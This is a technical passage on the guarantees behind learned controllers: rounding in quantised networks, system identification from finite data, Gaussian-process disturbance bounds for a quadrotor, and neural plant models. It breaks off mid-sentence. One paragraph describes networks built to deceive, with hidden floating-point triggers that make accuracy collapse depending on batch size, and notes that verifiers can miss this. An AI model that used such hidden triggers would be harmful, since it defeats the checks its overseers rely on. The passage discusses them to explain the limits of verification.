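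Randomisation helped Minitaur once the simulator included the right effects. It made performance more consistent across simulated conditions and narrowed the gap to hardware, but lowered the average score in simulation. The robot stayed upright for the full six seconds or so in all nine hardware runs of the best group. To guarantee this, engineers would have to verify the trained controller over the whole range, or test it on fresh random samples and accept a statistical claim that holds only for the distribution they chose to sample from.

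### Rounding in the deployed network

Neural network verifiers usually assume exact real arithmetic, but the computer running the controller rounds its results. Small processors often run quantised networks, which store every weight and neuron value as a multiple of a fixed step. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) showed that a property of the exact network can fail in the quantised one, and that adding bits can break a property that held with fewer.

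Rounding alone can produce this effect. The number 5/16 rounds to 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8 at one, two and three binary places. If a vehicle brakes whenever its network's output exceeds 0.3, an exact output of 5/16 triggers the brakes. Rounding that output to one or three places also triggers them, but rounding it to two places does not. Testing a coarser and a finer version therefore doesn't show how a version in between will behave.

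Giacobbe and colleagues instead translated the integer arithmetic, bit by bit, into a logical formula that an automated solver can check. They tested the method on an 890-neuron network that recognises handwritten digits, searching for attacks, small changes to an image that change the network's answer. The solver took a median of 3 hours 41 minutes to find an attack, and at most 16 hours. A verifier that assumed real numbers gave false results about the quantised networks, more often as the number of bits fell. A 2019 version of their work also compared precisions on a neural controller that balances a pendulum. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) reduces the solver's work by bounding each variable and then giving it only as many bits as it needs.

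Ordinary floating-point numbers have much smaller rounding errors, but these can still matter when a proof leaves almost no margin. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such cases by dimming an image until a verifier could only just prove that no small change would alter its classification. They then searched the permitted changes for one that did alter it when the network ran on real hardware. They tried 64 images on five implementations of the same arithmetic and found one in 82 of 320 cases.

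CROWN, which Everett and colleagues used for the quadrotor, certified none of the dimmed digit images that Jia and Rinard tried, because its bounds are looser. The looseness gives some protection against rounding but doesn't guarantee a correct result, and Jia and Rinard also built a network for which CROWN's result was wrong.

The order of operations can matter as much as their precision. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because the 1 is lost to rounding, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues used sums like this as the hidden triggers in their deceptive networks. With the same software on the same type of processor, one network classified 98.11% of test images correctly when it processed ten at a time and 0.11% when it processed them singly. A verifier that correctly bounds the result in exact arithmetic can miss such behaviour.

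A verifier can still bound the rounded result if the machine always performs operations in the same order and the verifier uses that order and the machine's precision and rounding rule. Fixed-point arithmetic, which quantised networks use, can also bound the error. Engineers can then enlarge the disturbance set by this bound. For example, truncating a command to four binary places changes it by up to 1/16. In the loop x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + w(k), an extra error of that size raises the invariant bound from 1 to 1.625, not counting rounding inside the network.

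## Linear models identified from finite data

Engineers can work out a bound on rounding error from the processor's arithmetic, but a plant's coefficients usually have to come from tests. They run the machine, fit a model to the recordings, and then have to decide how far the fit might be from the real plant. Control theorists call this system identification. They understand it best for a linear plant with unknown matrices A and B:

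x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k)

*On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) covers this problem from the test data to the finished controller. Its method, coarse-ID control, estimates a model, bounds its error, and designs a single controller meant to work for every model within that bound.

### From test runs to a controller

The simulated example has three states and three commands. The rows of A are (1.01, 0.01, 0), (0.01, 1.01, 0.01) and (0, 0.01, 1.01), and B is the identity matrix, so each command acts directly on one state. Without control, the states grow by up to 2.4% per step.

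Each test, or rollout, starts with all states at zero and lasts six steps. The commands are random because data from a plant that barely moves contain little information about its coefficients. Frequent restarts keep the unstable plant's state from growing too large. Least squares then gives the matrices Â and B̂ that predict the recorded next states with the smallest total squared error. With a stated confidence, Â is within an error bound ε_A of A, and B̂ is within an error bound ε_B of B.

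The controller is an LQR that has to tolerate these errors. With one state and the command u = −kx, the estimated loop coefficient is c = â − b̂k, and the true one differs from it by at most ε_A + ε_B|k|. The loop is therefore stable for every model within the bound if

|c| + ε_A + ε_B|k| < 1

Dean and colleagues use a matrix version of this test, and search for the controller with the lowest guaranteed cost among those that pass.

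A single state of their example shows why the error matters. The objective weights commands a thousand times as heavily as deviations, so the optimal controller uses small commands. With a = 1.01 and b = 1, the best gain is 0.042, which gives a stable loop coefficient of 0.968. Suppose b is known but the tests give â = 0.95. The state of this model decays without control, so the best gain for it is only 0.009. On the real plant, that gain gives a loop coefficient of 1.001, and the state grows without limit. A robust design with ε_A = 0.06 would also have to stabilize a = 1.01, which requires a gain above 0.01.

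### What the error bound depends on

To prove a rate, Dean and colleagues used only the last transition of each rollout, which makes the data independent. For N rollouts, n states and p commands, the bounds at confidence 1−δ are

ε_A = (16σ_w/√λ) √((n + 2p) ln(36/δ) / N)

ε_B = (16σ_w/σ_u) √((n + 2p) ln(36/δ) / N)

Here σ_w and σ_u are the standard deviations of the noise and the random commands. The excitation λ is the variance of the final state in the direction that varies least. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. Stronger commands reduce the error. For a given error, the number of rollouts needed grows in proportion to n + 2p.

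The theorem's constants are very conservative. At 95% confidence, it needs at least 119 rollouts of the three-state plant, and with 119 it bounds the error in B by 11.3, although B has size 1. Reducing that bound to 0.1 would take about 1.5 million rollouts. The same paper proves a tighter result that uses the recorded states and commands to confine the error to an ellipsoid. With typical data, fewer than 5,000 rollouts would then be enough to reach 0.1.

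Both results require independent samples, so they leave most of each rollout unused. For their experiment, Dean and colleagues used all the data and estimated the error with a bootstrap. They simulated 2,000 new data sets from the fitted model, fitted a model to each, and took the 95th percentile of the errors. These estimates were typically about twice the true error, which is a reasonable margin but not a proved bound. Because the bootstrap simulates a linear plant, it also can't reveal that the real one is nonlinear.

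### Robust and nominal design compared

Dean and colleagues repeated the identification 100 times and compared the robust controllers with nominal ones, which treat Â and B̂ as exact. After 60 rollouts, the nominal controller stabilised the true plant in only about 80 of the 100 repetitions. When it worked, it often had a lower cost than the robust controllers. But the nominal calculation doesn't show which controllers will fail, whereas the robust search returns no controller when the errors are too large.

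Much of the extra cost came from the formulation of the robust problem. Some controllers minimised the cost for the estimated model and only had to stabilise every model within the error bound. These performed nearly ten times better than controllers that minimised a bound on the worst-case cost.

The stability argument uses only the size of the model error and doesn't require the error to stay constant, so it should also cover a plant whose coefficients change after the tests, as long as they stay within ε_A and ε_B of the estimates. According to *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the whole approach depends on the true system lying in the estimated set. In the experiment, the simulated plant was exactly linear and the noise exactly Gaussian, so only bad luck or a poor bootstrap estimate could violate that condition.

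### Learning from a single run

Many machines can't restart from a chosen state hundreds of times. *Learning Without Mixing* (Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues, 2018) analyses least squares on one unbroken run of a plant excited only by noise. The error again shrinks as 1/√T, where T is now the number of steps in the run. The strength of the noise cancels out, because stronger noise also produces larger states to learn from.

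Earlier error bounds depended on how quickly the effect of past states fades, and they were worse for plants that settle slowly. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that such plants are easier to estimate. For a plant with one state and coefficient a, the typical error in estimating a from T steps is about √((1 − a²)/T). After 1,000 steps that is 0.027 for a = 0.5 and 0.0045 for a = 0.99. Stability, however, requires the closed-loop coefficient to stay below 1 in magnitude. The error is about 5% of the plant's distance from that limit in the first case and 45% in the second, so the plant that is easier to estimate may still be harder to control safely.

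Their main theorem covers plants that don't grow exponentially, which excludes the three-state example. They treat growing plants only when there is a single state, and in that case the error shrinks exponentially as the run gets longer. *Finite Time Identification in Unstable Linear Systems* (2017) proves bounds for unstable plants with several states, apart from a negligible set of exceptional matrices.

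A long run under feedback can also be uninformative. If the command is always u = −0.5x, a plant with a = 1 and b = 1 behaves exactly like one with a = 1.5 and b = 2, since both halve the state at every step, and no amount of such data can distinguish them. Adding a small random signal to the command makes them distinguishable, much as Åström's test signal would have helped the adaptive controller with drifting gains.

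### Keeping every consistent parameter

Set-membership identification assumes a bound on the noise and keeps every parameter value that could have produced the data within that bound, instead of starting from a best estimate. *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) cites Fogel and Huang's 1982 work as one of the method's early sources.

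If the plant is x(k+1) = ax(k) + w(k) with |w(k)| ≤ 0.1, and the state moves from 1 to 0.85, then a must lie between 0.75 and 0.95. If the state also moves from 2 to 1.7 at another step, then 2a lies between 1.6 and 1.8, which narrows the range for a to between 0.8 and 0.9. With several states and commands, each transition contributes a few linear inequalities, and the set of models consistent with the data is a polytope. The number of inequalities grows with the data, so many implementations use simpler approximations of this set.

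If the noise stays within its bound, the set is certain to contain the true parameters, even if an adversary chooses the noise. Randomness affects only how fast the set shrinks. Li and colleagues proved the first convergence rate for linear dynamical systems. If the noise comes close to its limits often enough, as uniform noise does, the width of the set falls roughly as 1/T, compared with 1/√T for least squares.

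Repeated tests from x = 1, with noise spread evenly over ±0.1, show the difference. The table uses the usual large-sample confidence interval.

| | Least squares | Set membership |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about noise | random, averages zero, extreme values rare | never exceeds a known bound |
| Guarantee | contains a with 95% confidence | contains a with certainty |
| Average width, 100 tests | 0.023 | 0.004 |
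| Average width, 10,000 tests | 0.0023 | 0.00004 |
| Width if engineers assume a noise bound of 0.12 | unchanged | never below 0.04 |

The set is so narrow because a single disturbance near +0.1 rules out almost every value of a below the true one, whereas least squares needs many tests to average out the noise. But in the last row, a noise bound only 20% too large makes the set wider than the confidence interval after just 100 tests. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) proves in general that, with a loose bound, the set converges to a neighbourhood of the truth instead of to the truth itself. Gaussian noise has no bound, so a confidence region is the better choice for plants with such noise.

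In several dimensions the confidence region is an ellipsoid, and the theoretical advantage of set membership is less clear, because the rate that Li and colleagues proved gets worse quickly as states are added. They suspect this comes from the proof, since it doesn't appear in their simulations. In their simulation of a linearised Boeing 747 model, set membership gave sets that were smaller than the 90% confidence regions from least squares and shrank faster.

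### A set that excludes the truth

Suppose the true coefficient is 0.95 and the noise can reach 0.2, while the engineers still assume 0.1. The same two transitions can occur, with w = −0.1 for the step from 1 to 0.85 and w = −0.2 for the step from 2 to 1.7. The engineers again get the range 0.8 to 0.9, which excludes the true value. Because this range isn't empty, they can't tell from the data that their noise bound is wrong.

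A proof based on this set would imply that x never leaves the interval [−1, 1] once inside it, because 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. In the real plant, x can come arbitrarily close to 0.2/(1 − 0.95) = 4.

More data may expose the mistake. If the state later moves from 2 to 2.1, a would have to lie between 1.0 and 1.1. No value of a then fits all three transitions, so at least one assumption must be false. If every test starts from 2 and the noise is uniformly distributed over ±0.2, the chance that the set is non-empty but excludes the true value is 50% after two tests and about 1% after ten.

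A steady disturbance is harder to detect. If a constant wind adds 0.2 at every step, every test from 2 ends at 2.1 and gives the range 1.0 to 1.1, so repeating the test never reveals that the set is wrong. A test from −2 would end at −1.7 and give the range 0.8 to 0.9, which does not overlap the first range. A set can therefore stay consistent with the data for a long time because the tests never push the plant in the direction that would contradict it.

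Engineers might estimate the noise bound from the data by choosing the smallest bound that leaves the set non-empty. For the two original transitions, that bound is zero because a = 0.85 fits both exactly. Li and colleagues show that for any finite data set, this estimate is at most the true bound, so the resulting set can exclude the true parameters. They add a margin that shrinks as data accumulate, but calculating it requires knowing how often the noise comes close to its limits.

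*Set-Membership Localization via Range Measurements* (2026) addresses a similar problem in locating an object from distance measurements. In its simulations, one measurement in ten could break the assumed 2% error bound, with errors of up to 50%. Where necessary, the method widened the bounds just enough to allow a solution set of a chosen minimum size. This makes the bounds consistent with the measurements, but the solution set can still exclude the object's true location.

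### When the plant isn't linear

As data are added, a confidence interval shrinks around the value the fit converges to, whether or not that value is correct. *Learning Linearized Models from Nonlinear Systems under Initialization Constraints with Finite Data* (Xin, She and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a simulated pendulum. In the equation for the pendulum's next velocity, gravity contributes −0.98 sin x₁, where x₁ is the angle in radians. The correct linear model for small angles replaces this term with −0.98x₁.

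Suppose the tests that vary the angle start at +1.2 and −1.2. As the number of tests grows, least squares converges to a coefficient of −0.98 sin(1.2)/1.2, or about −0.76, which understates gravity near the bottom by 22%. Starting at ±0.6 gives a much closer value, −0.92, but the smaller motion is harder to distinguish from noise. Xin and colleagues' error bound includes both effects. If q is the size of the starting displacement and N is the number of tests, the noise term is proportional to 1/(q√N) and the nonlinearity term to q. Shrinking q as N^(−1/4) makes the bound fall at the same rate, so halving it takes 16 times as many tests, compared with four times for a truly linear plant.

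A single long run with random commands did much worse: the error levelled off at about 1, as large as the main entries of A, even when the commands were small. The noise and commands kept pushing the pendulum to angles where the linear model doesn't hold. *Accurate Parameter Estimation for Risk-aware Autonomous Systems* (2020) concentrates the input at chosen frequencies instead of using random commands, and assumes that the unmodelled part of the dynamics changes at a limited rate as the state changes.

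Even a perfectly estimated small-angle model has an error that more data can't remove. The model mispredicts the next velocity by 0.035 at an angle of 0.6 and by 0.26 at an angle of 1.2. A proof has to include this error in the disturbance set.

### Noisy sensors and drifting coefficients

Sensor noise also biases the estimate. If a = 0.95 and the variance of the sensor noise is a tenth of the variance of the state, ordinary least squares converges to 0.95/1.1, or about 0.86, because the noise weakens the correlation between successive readings. The plant then appears to settle faster than it does. *Error-In-Variables Methods for Efficient System Identification with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2025) analyses two corrected estimators. One requires A to be invertible, and the other needs an estimate of the sensor noise, so any error in that estimate carries over to the result. Sensor noise also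 affects set-membership estimation. *Set-Membership Estimation for Fault Diagnosis of Nonlinear Systems* (2024) shows that the set excludes some possible parameter values if sensor noise is ignored, and it enlarges the set to include them.

Drift produces the most misleading confidence intervals. Suppose that a rises steadily from 0.85 to 0.95 over 10,000 tests from x = 1, with noise again spread over ±0.1. Least squares gives about 0.90, with a nominal 95% interval of roughly ±0.001, although the current value is 0.95. Set membership would almost certainly produce an empty set, because no single value of a would fit both the early and late transitions. If the noise rarely came near its limits, the set might not be empty.

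The obvious remedy is to discard old data. *Online sparse Bayesian identification of nonlinear time-varying systems* (2026) notes that if coefficients change by at most δ per step, a sample h steps old can be wrong by about hδ. (Here δ is a drift rate, not a confidence parameter.) In the example, the drift is 0.00001 per test. Using only the last 320 tests gives an error of about 0.0016 from drift and typically 0.003 from noise, far less than the 0.05 error from using all the tests. But this window suits only that drift rate, and a sudden change, such as a tyre losing pressure, invalidates any bound based on slow drift.

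### Bounds that allow for a wrong model

If engineers know the form of the nonlinearity, they can include it in the fit. *Finite-sample bounds for multi-output system identification* (2026) covers plants whose equations are nonlinear in the state but linear in the unknown parameters. Replacing x₁ with sin x₁ in the regression puts the pendulum in this class and removes the bias. The paper bounds the one-step prediction error for every state and command at once, with a stated confidence, and the bound is larger where the data are less informative. The result requires measurements of the full state and a correct list of the terms in the plant's equations.

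Where the form is unknown, some recent results add an explicit term for what the model leaves out. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) fits a model that keeps only a finite stretch of the plant's response to past and future inputs. The error relative to the complete response therefore includes a fixed amount for the part cut off, which more data doesn't reduce if the model stays the same. Other methods avoid a fixed linear form, for instance by using Gaussian processes, or compute reachable sets for all models that fit the data.

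*Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (2024) examines how model error affects a controller that keeps learning while it runs. The controller represents the plant as a combination of a few basic models, which engineers can learn beforehand from related plants. If this representation is slightly wrong, the total excess cost includes a term that grows in proportion to running time, so the controller's performance never reaches the optimum. Over a short run this term is small, and the controller can outperform one that starts without prior knowledge.

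The same trade-off appears when engineers choose from a finite list of candidate models. Chatzikiriakos and Iannelli (2026), in *Finite-Sample LTI System Identification from a Misspecified Finite Model Set*, drop the usual assumption that the true plant is on the list. They prove a lower bound on the failure probability of any identification method and an upper bound for one existing method. Their results illustrate when a list without the true plant is still better than no list.

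## Gaussian process models of a quadrotor's unknown dynamics

When engineers don't know the form of the dynamics missing from a plant model, they can learn the model error as a function of the state. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) does this with quadrotors that learn to follow a vertical path close to the floor. A learning controller flies the drone most of the time. A safety controller takes over at the edge of a computed safe set, or earlier if new measurements cast doubt on the model.

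### Predicting the model error

The plant model has two states, the altitude p and the vertical velocity v:

p′ = v

v′ = k_T u + k₀ − 9.8 + d(p, v)

The thrust command u lies between 0 and 1. Fisac and colleagues found the constants k_T and k₀ by putting the drone on a scale and recording how the load fell as the thrust rose. The function d covers every other vertical force, and they assume it depends only on the state. Subtracting the model's predicted acceleration from the measured one gives a noisy sample of d.

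A Gaussian process turns such samples into a prediction for every state, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. It needs a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that sets how closely the errors at two states should be related. A common choice, which Fisac and colleagues also used, is the squared exponential kernel. For two states a distance s apart, its basic form is

k(x, x′) = exp(−s²/(2l²))

The length scale l is roughly the distance over which the error can change appreciably. Given N measurements, collected in a vector y, the prediction is

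μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x)

The matrix K contains the kernel values between the measured states, the vector k(x) contains those between x and the measured states, and λ is the assumed variance of the measurement noise.

Suppose that d depends only on altitude, that l is 0.5 m and λ is 0.01, and that σ is 1 m/s² before any measurement. One reading of −0.8 m/s² at 1 m then gives these predictions, in m/s²:

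| Altitude | μ | σ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | −0.79 | 0.10 | −0.99 to −0.60 |
| 1.5 m | −0.48 | 0.80 | −2.04 to 1.08 |
| 2.5 m | −0.01 | 1.00 | −1.97 to 1.95 |

Fisac and colleagues use this 95% interval, μ(x) ± 1.96σ(x), as the disturbance set at state x. The set is narrow where the drone has flown and wide elsewhere. A single bound for the whole room would have to be wide enough to cover the disturbance at the worst state.

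The formula for σ doesn't contain y, so with a fixed kernel, σ depends on where the drone took its measurements and not on the values it measured. Even contradictory readings therefore narrow the interval. Fisac and colleagues refit the kernel's constants to the data each time they compute a new disturbance set, and keep them fixed in between.

### From disturbance set to safe set

The drone has to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m. Fisac and colleagues model this as a game in which the controller acts to keep the drone within these limits and the disturbance, which can take any value in its set, acts to push it out. The safety function V(x) is the drone's smallest margin to the floor or ceiling over its trajectory from state x when both sides play optimally. The safe set consists of the states where V is zero or positive. They compute V and the safest command at each state by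 solving a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, on a grid of states.

A smaller disturbance set lets the learning controller fly closer to the floor. Suppose a drone is falling at 2 m/s and, at full thrust, accelerates upwards at 5 m/s² after subtracting gravity. If the disturbance can reduce this acceleration by up to 1.5 m/s², the drone needs 2²/(2 × 3.5), or 0.57 m, to stop. If measurements show that the reduction is at most 0.5 m/s², it needs only 0.44 m.

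If the disturbance set is correct everywhere, the learning controller can apply any input inside the safe set, provided that the safety controller takes over at the boundary. A weaker condition is enough. A drone that starts with a margin of 0.4 m has to pass through every smaller margin before it hits anything. If the disturbance set is correct at every state where the margin V is, for example, 0.2 m, the safety controller can keep the margin from falling below that value, even if the set is wrong elsewhere.

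Ideally, the drone would continually calculate the probability that such a level exists. Fisac and colleagues found this impractical because the available numerical methods handle only about 25 sampled states at a time. In the flights, they instead used a local check, which computes the probability that the error at the drone's current state lies in its disturbance set, given all measurements so far. The learning controller keeps control only while V is positive and this probability stays above a threshold.

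The probability starts at 95%. It falls to 83% if new readings shift μ by one standard deviation, and to 48% if they shift it by two. These figures leave σ at its earlier value, as Fisac and colleagues did in flight to simplify the software. The local check doesn't guarantee safety for the rest of the flight, because the model could be right at the current state and wrong just below it.

### The flights

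A motion-capture system supplied the drone's position and velocity, and a separate controller kept it level, so the experiments tested vertical flight only.

In one flight, which used no Gaussian process, the learning controller began with all its weights at zero, and the drone dropped from mid-air. The safety controller, designed for errors of up to ±1.5 m/s², applied full thrust and stopped the drone just above the floor. For a while the safety controller intervened so often that it slowed the learning, because the algorithm learns little from data recorded while another controller is flying. After about 60 s the drone roughly followed its path, which alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1 m.

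Another flight started with the same bound and replaced it with a learned one after 10 s. The first learned bound was based on only a few data points and was too optimistic, so the resulting safe set let the drone fly lower than the next model would allow. As the measured errors approached the edge of the disturbance set, the local check repeatedly triggered the safety controller, which kept the drone away from the floor. A second model, built from 20 s of data, gave a safe set between the original and the optimistic one, and the check triggered no further interventions.

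The last experiment used a lighter drone and a fixed error bound of ±2 m/s². About 45 s into the flight, Fisac and colleagues switched on a fan on the floor that blew sideways and slightly upwards at the drone. The controller that kept the drone level had to work harder in the wind, and this disturbed the drone's vertical motion. Without the local check, the drone struck the floor several times, although the safety controller was still active. With the check, the drone detected the mismatch and stayed out of the windy region for the rest of the flight.

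This is good evidence that the check helps, because the safety controller was the same in both cases. But it is a single comparison, and the wind grew stronger towards the floor, so the drone encountered weaker wind first, while it still had room to retreat. A sudden gust at 0.1 m would have given no such warning. The fan also violates the assumption that d depends only on the state, since the error at the same altitude was different before and after 45 s. For slow changes, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time to the kernel's inputs so that old readings count for less.

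### One state at a time or all states at once

The 95% confidence level in these flights applies to each state separately, but a safety proof needs the disturbance set to be correct at many states at once. If a flight passed through 20 states with independent errors, all 20 intervals would be correct only 36% of the time. Errors at neighbouring states are related, so the actual probability for a small region is higher, but it cannot exceed 95%.

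The 95% is also a Bayesian probability, which assumes that nature drew d at random from the Gaussian process. A real drone has one fixed error function. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved a bound for a fixed function f, in which only the measurement noise is random. With probability at least 1−δ, every state x satisfies

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x)

after every measurement, with

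β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

A set built from this bound covers the error at all states simultaneously. The probability is over the data used to learn f, so gusts during later flights must be handled separately.

B is an upper limit on the norm of f in the function space that belongs to the kernel, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The functions in this space are weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at different states, and limits of such sums. If f is the sum of αᵢk(·, xᵢ), its squared norm is the sum of αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs. When k(x, x) = 1, a function with norm at most B satisfies

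|f(x)| ≤ B and |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ B√(2 − 2k(x, x′))

The norm therefore limits both how large the error can be and how abruptly it can change. With the squared exponential kernel, an error that changes by 1 within a tenth of a length scale has a norm of at least 10.

The measurement noise must be no more likely to take extreme values than a Gaussian with standard deviation R, and it must average zero given everything measured before it. Accelerations computed from successive position readings usually break the second condition, because an error in one position reading affects several accelerations.

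The information gain γ is the most that N measurements could reduce the uncertainty about f if they were taken at the best possible places. It equals the largest possible value of ½ ln det(I + K/λ) over those choices of places. It grows with N, but for the squared exponential kernel in d dimensions it grows no faster than about (ln N)^(d+1).

With B = 2, R = 0.5, γ = 10 and δ = 0.01, β is 4.8, more than twice the 1.96 used in the flights. Reducing δ to 0.0001 raises β only to 5.2, whereas doubling B raises it to 6.8. A more cautious assumption about f can therefore increase β much more than requiring higher confidence against unlucky noise.

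The theorem also sets λ slightly above 1, however small the real noise is. In the table above, where λ was 0.01, one measurement reduced σ from 1 to 0.10 at the state where it was taken. With λ = 1, the same reduction takes about a hundred measurements at that state.

### Growing a stable region

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses the same bound to prove that a machine returns to its target. The Lyapunov function must fall at every step, as in the work of Yang and colleagues, but the next state is known only to within βσ(x). If the function changes by at most L per unit of distance, its next value is at most its value at the predicted state plus Lβσ(x). The proof holds for a region where the function is below a fixed value if this upper limit is less than the function's current value at every state in the region.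 The method checks this on a grid, with an extra margin for the states between grid points.

The machine then takes its next measurement at the most uncertain combination of state and command from which it can still recover. This reduces σ, so the verified region can grow. In a simulated test, a neural network balanced a pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover from large angles. The initial model underestimated the mass and left out friction. After 50 measurements, the verified region had grown considerably and still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell.

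For this experiment, however, Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 because the theoretical value was too conservative. They state that the decrease condition then holds with high probability at each state separately, rather than jointly over all states. The theorem about the whole region therefore doesn't cover the experiment.

### A small constant in place of β

The same substitution is common. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) lists several control papers that use a constant β and notes that the theoretical β grows with the data. Nobody has a principled way to derive the constant from properties of the machine.

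In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) measured how often a function leaves the interval μ ± 2σ. They generated 100 functions with a norm of 10, drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each, and computed the interval for each data set. On average, the function left the interval at one or more points in 27% of the data sets. This rate varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points.

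The interval failed partly because the measurements covered only a quarter of the range on which the researchers checked it. Far from the data, μ is close to 0 and σ is close to 1, so using β = 2 amounts to assuming that f stays within ±2. A function with a norm of 10 can reach 10. The failures are weaker evidence about the interval's reliability where data are plentiful.

They then tested SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a machine by trying new settings on it. SafeOpt tries a setting only if the lower end of the interval for its performance is above a safety threshold. With β = 2, it tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on one of the generated functions. SafeOpt is meant for machines that must not fail even once, so engineers can't find a better β by trial and error.

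A flight with a small β can still be safe despite these results. Fisac and colleagues' drone stayed off the floor with a β of 1.96, helped by the local check, and other teams have reported successful experiments with SafeOpt. But each success is evidence about the machine tested, and the theorem does not strengthen that evidence.

### Computing β from the data

One remedy is to calculate β for the measurements actually taken, instead of for the most informative ones possible. For λ below 1, the 2024 paper by Fiedler and colleagues gives

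β = B + (R/√λ)√(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

A smaller λ shrinks σ but raises β. The 2021 version omits the division by √λ, so its β is smaller when λ is below 1.

In the 2021 experiments, Fiedler and colleagues drew 10,000 data sets of 50 measurements from each of 50 functions. With the correct kernel, β averaged between 4.2 and 5.0, depending on δ and the type of kernel, and every function stayed inside its bound for every data set. In a simulated mass-spring-damper with unknown friction, they learned the friction from 100 measurements and passed the learned disturbance set to an existing robust controller. This set left the controller much more room than the original bound of ±7, and the controller's guarantees held with 99.9% probability if the kernel and B were right.

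Another test used a wrong kernel, with a length scale of 0.5 when the true functions had a length scale of 0.2. The true functions were therefore less smooth than the kernel implied. In the table, a function counts as a failure if it left its bound in more than a fraction δ of its data sets.

| δ | Average β, correct kernel | Average β, wrong kernel | Failures among 50 functions, wrong kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
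| 0.1 | 4.20 | 3.88 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 4.45 | 4.16 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 4.67 | 4.41 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 4.88 | 4.64 | 13 |

The wrong kernel gave a smaller β, so its bound looked better than the correct one. Test functions built in the usual way, as random sums of kernel copies, produced no failures, so a benchmark that uses them could hide the problem.

Assuming too short a length scale is safer. According to the 2021 paper, the bound then holds without any change, and the experiment produced no violations when the two length scales were swapped. Strictly, though, B has to grow, because a smooth function has a larger norm under a kernel with a shorter length scale. In one dimension, going from 0.5 to 0.2 can raise the norm by a factor of up to √2.5, or about 1.6. A shorter length scale also makes σ rise faster away from the data, so the drone needs more measurements to cover the same region.

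Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe also derived a bound that allows for a limited difference between the assumed kernel and the true one. It contained every function in every test, but its average width was about 95. For functions with a norm of 2, like the one the paper plots, B alone confines the values to ±2, so a set that wide is useless for control.

Engineers usually fit the length scale to the same data they use for prediction, as Fisac and colleagues did. None of these bounds covers that step, and theory for it is emerging slowly.

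### Replacing the norm with a slope

Even after computing β correctly, an engineer still has to choose B, the bound on the norm. Data can show that B is too small but not that it is large enough, because a narrow spike between two measurements would raise the norm without changing either reading. B is also hard to derive from physics. An engineer may know a limit on how much the air flow under a drone can change its acceleration per metre, but has no similar intuition for a norm of 2 or 10.

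The 2024 paper by Fiedler and colleagues therefore proposes an algorithm, LoSBO, whose safety depends on a known limit on the slope of f instead of on B. Suppose the model error at one altitude lies between −0.9 and −0.7 m/s² and changes by at most 2 m/s² per metre. At 0.2 m away, it must lie between −1.3 and −0.3 m/s², whichever kernel is used. The algorithm still uses the Gaussian process to help choose the next measurement, so a bad kernel makes the search less efficient but doesn't affect its safety. In simulations on several classes of functions, LoSBO was safe and performed better than the existing method.

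However, someone has to know the slope limit in advance. Estimating it from measurements doesn't work here, because every measurement already has to be safe. An abrupt change, such as the edge of the fan's airflow, could also exceed a limit that was reasonable for still air. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) discusses the same safety problem for control engineering.

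### More states

The drone and the pendulum each have two states. A grid with 100 points per state has 10,000 points for two states and 10²⁴ for a 12-state quadrotor, so neither the safety function nor the Lyapunov check can be applied directly to the quadrotor. Fisac and colleagues point to methods that split a large plant into loosely connected parts, and Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest a grid that is fine only where necessary. SafeOpt and LoSBO have the same difficulty when they tune many settings at once. LoS-GP-UCB, a variant also from the 2024 paper, works without a grid and keeps the safety guarantee, but only for a moderate number of settings.

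Exact prediction also becomes slow as data accumulate, because it requires factorising an N × N matrix. The work grows with the cube of N, so ten times as many measurements take about a thousand times as long. Using only a subset of the measurements leaves the bound valid if the kernel stays the same, but it increases σ, which enlarges the disturbance set and shrinks the safe set.

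## Neural networks as models of the plant

A trained neural network takes the same time to make a prediction no matter how many measurements it was trained on, so it avoids the slowdown that limits Gaussian processes. Engineers often fit a network to recorded transitions and use it as the plant model f. Any proof then applies to the network, which may differ from the real plant at states nobody recorded.

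### Composing plant and controller

If the plant model f and the controller π are both networks, feeding the output of π into f gives one larger network, g(x) = f(x, π(x)), which maps each state to the next. CROWN can bound g above and below with linear functions, as it does for a controller alone. Repeating this at every step gives an over-approximation of the reachable set.

Errors in the bounds build up with each repetition. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, avoid the repetition with a function B that they need to check over one step only. Their model adds Gaussian noise to the output of g. B is never negative, is at most η at the starting states and at least 1 at unsafe states, and its expected value rises by at most β in one step from any safe state. An inequality for supermartingales then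 gives

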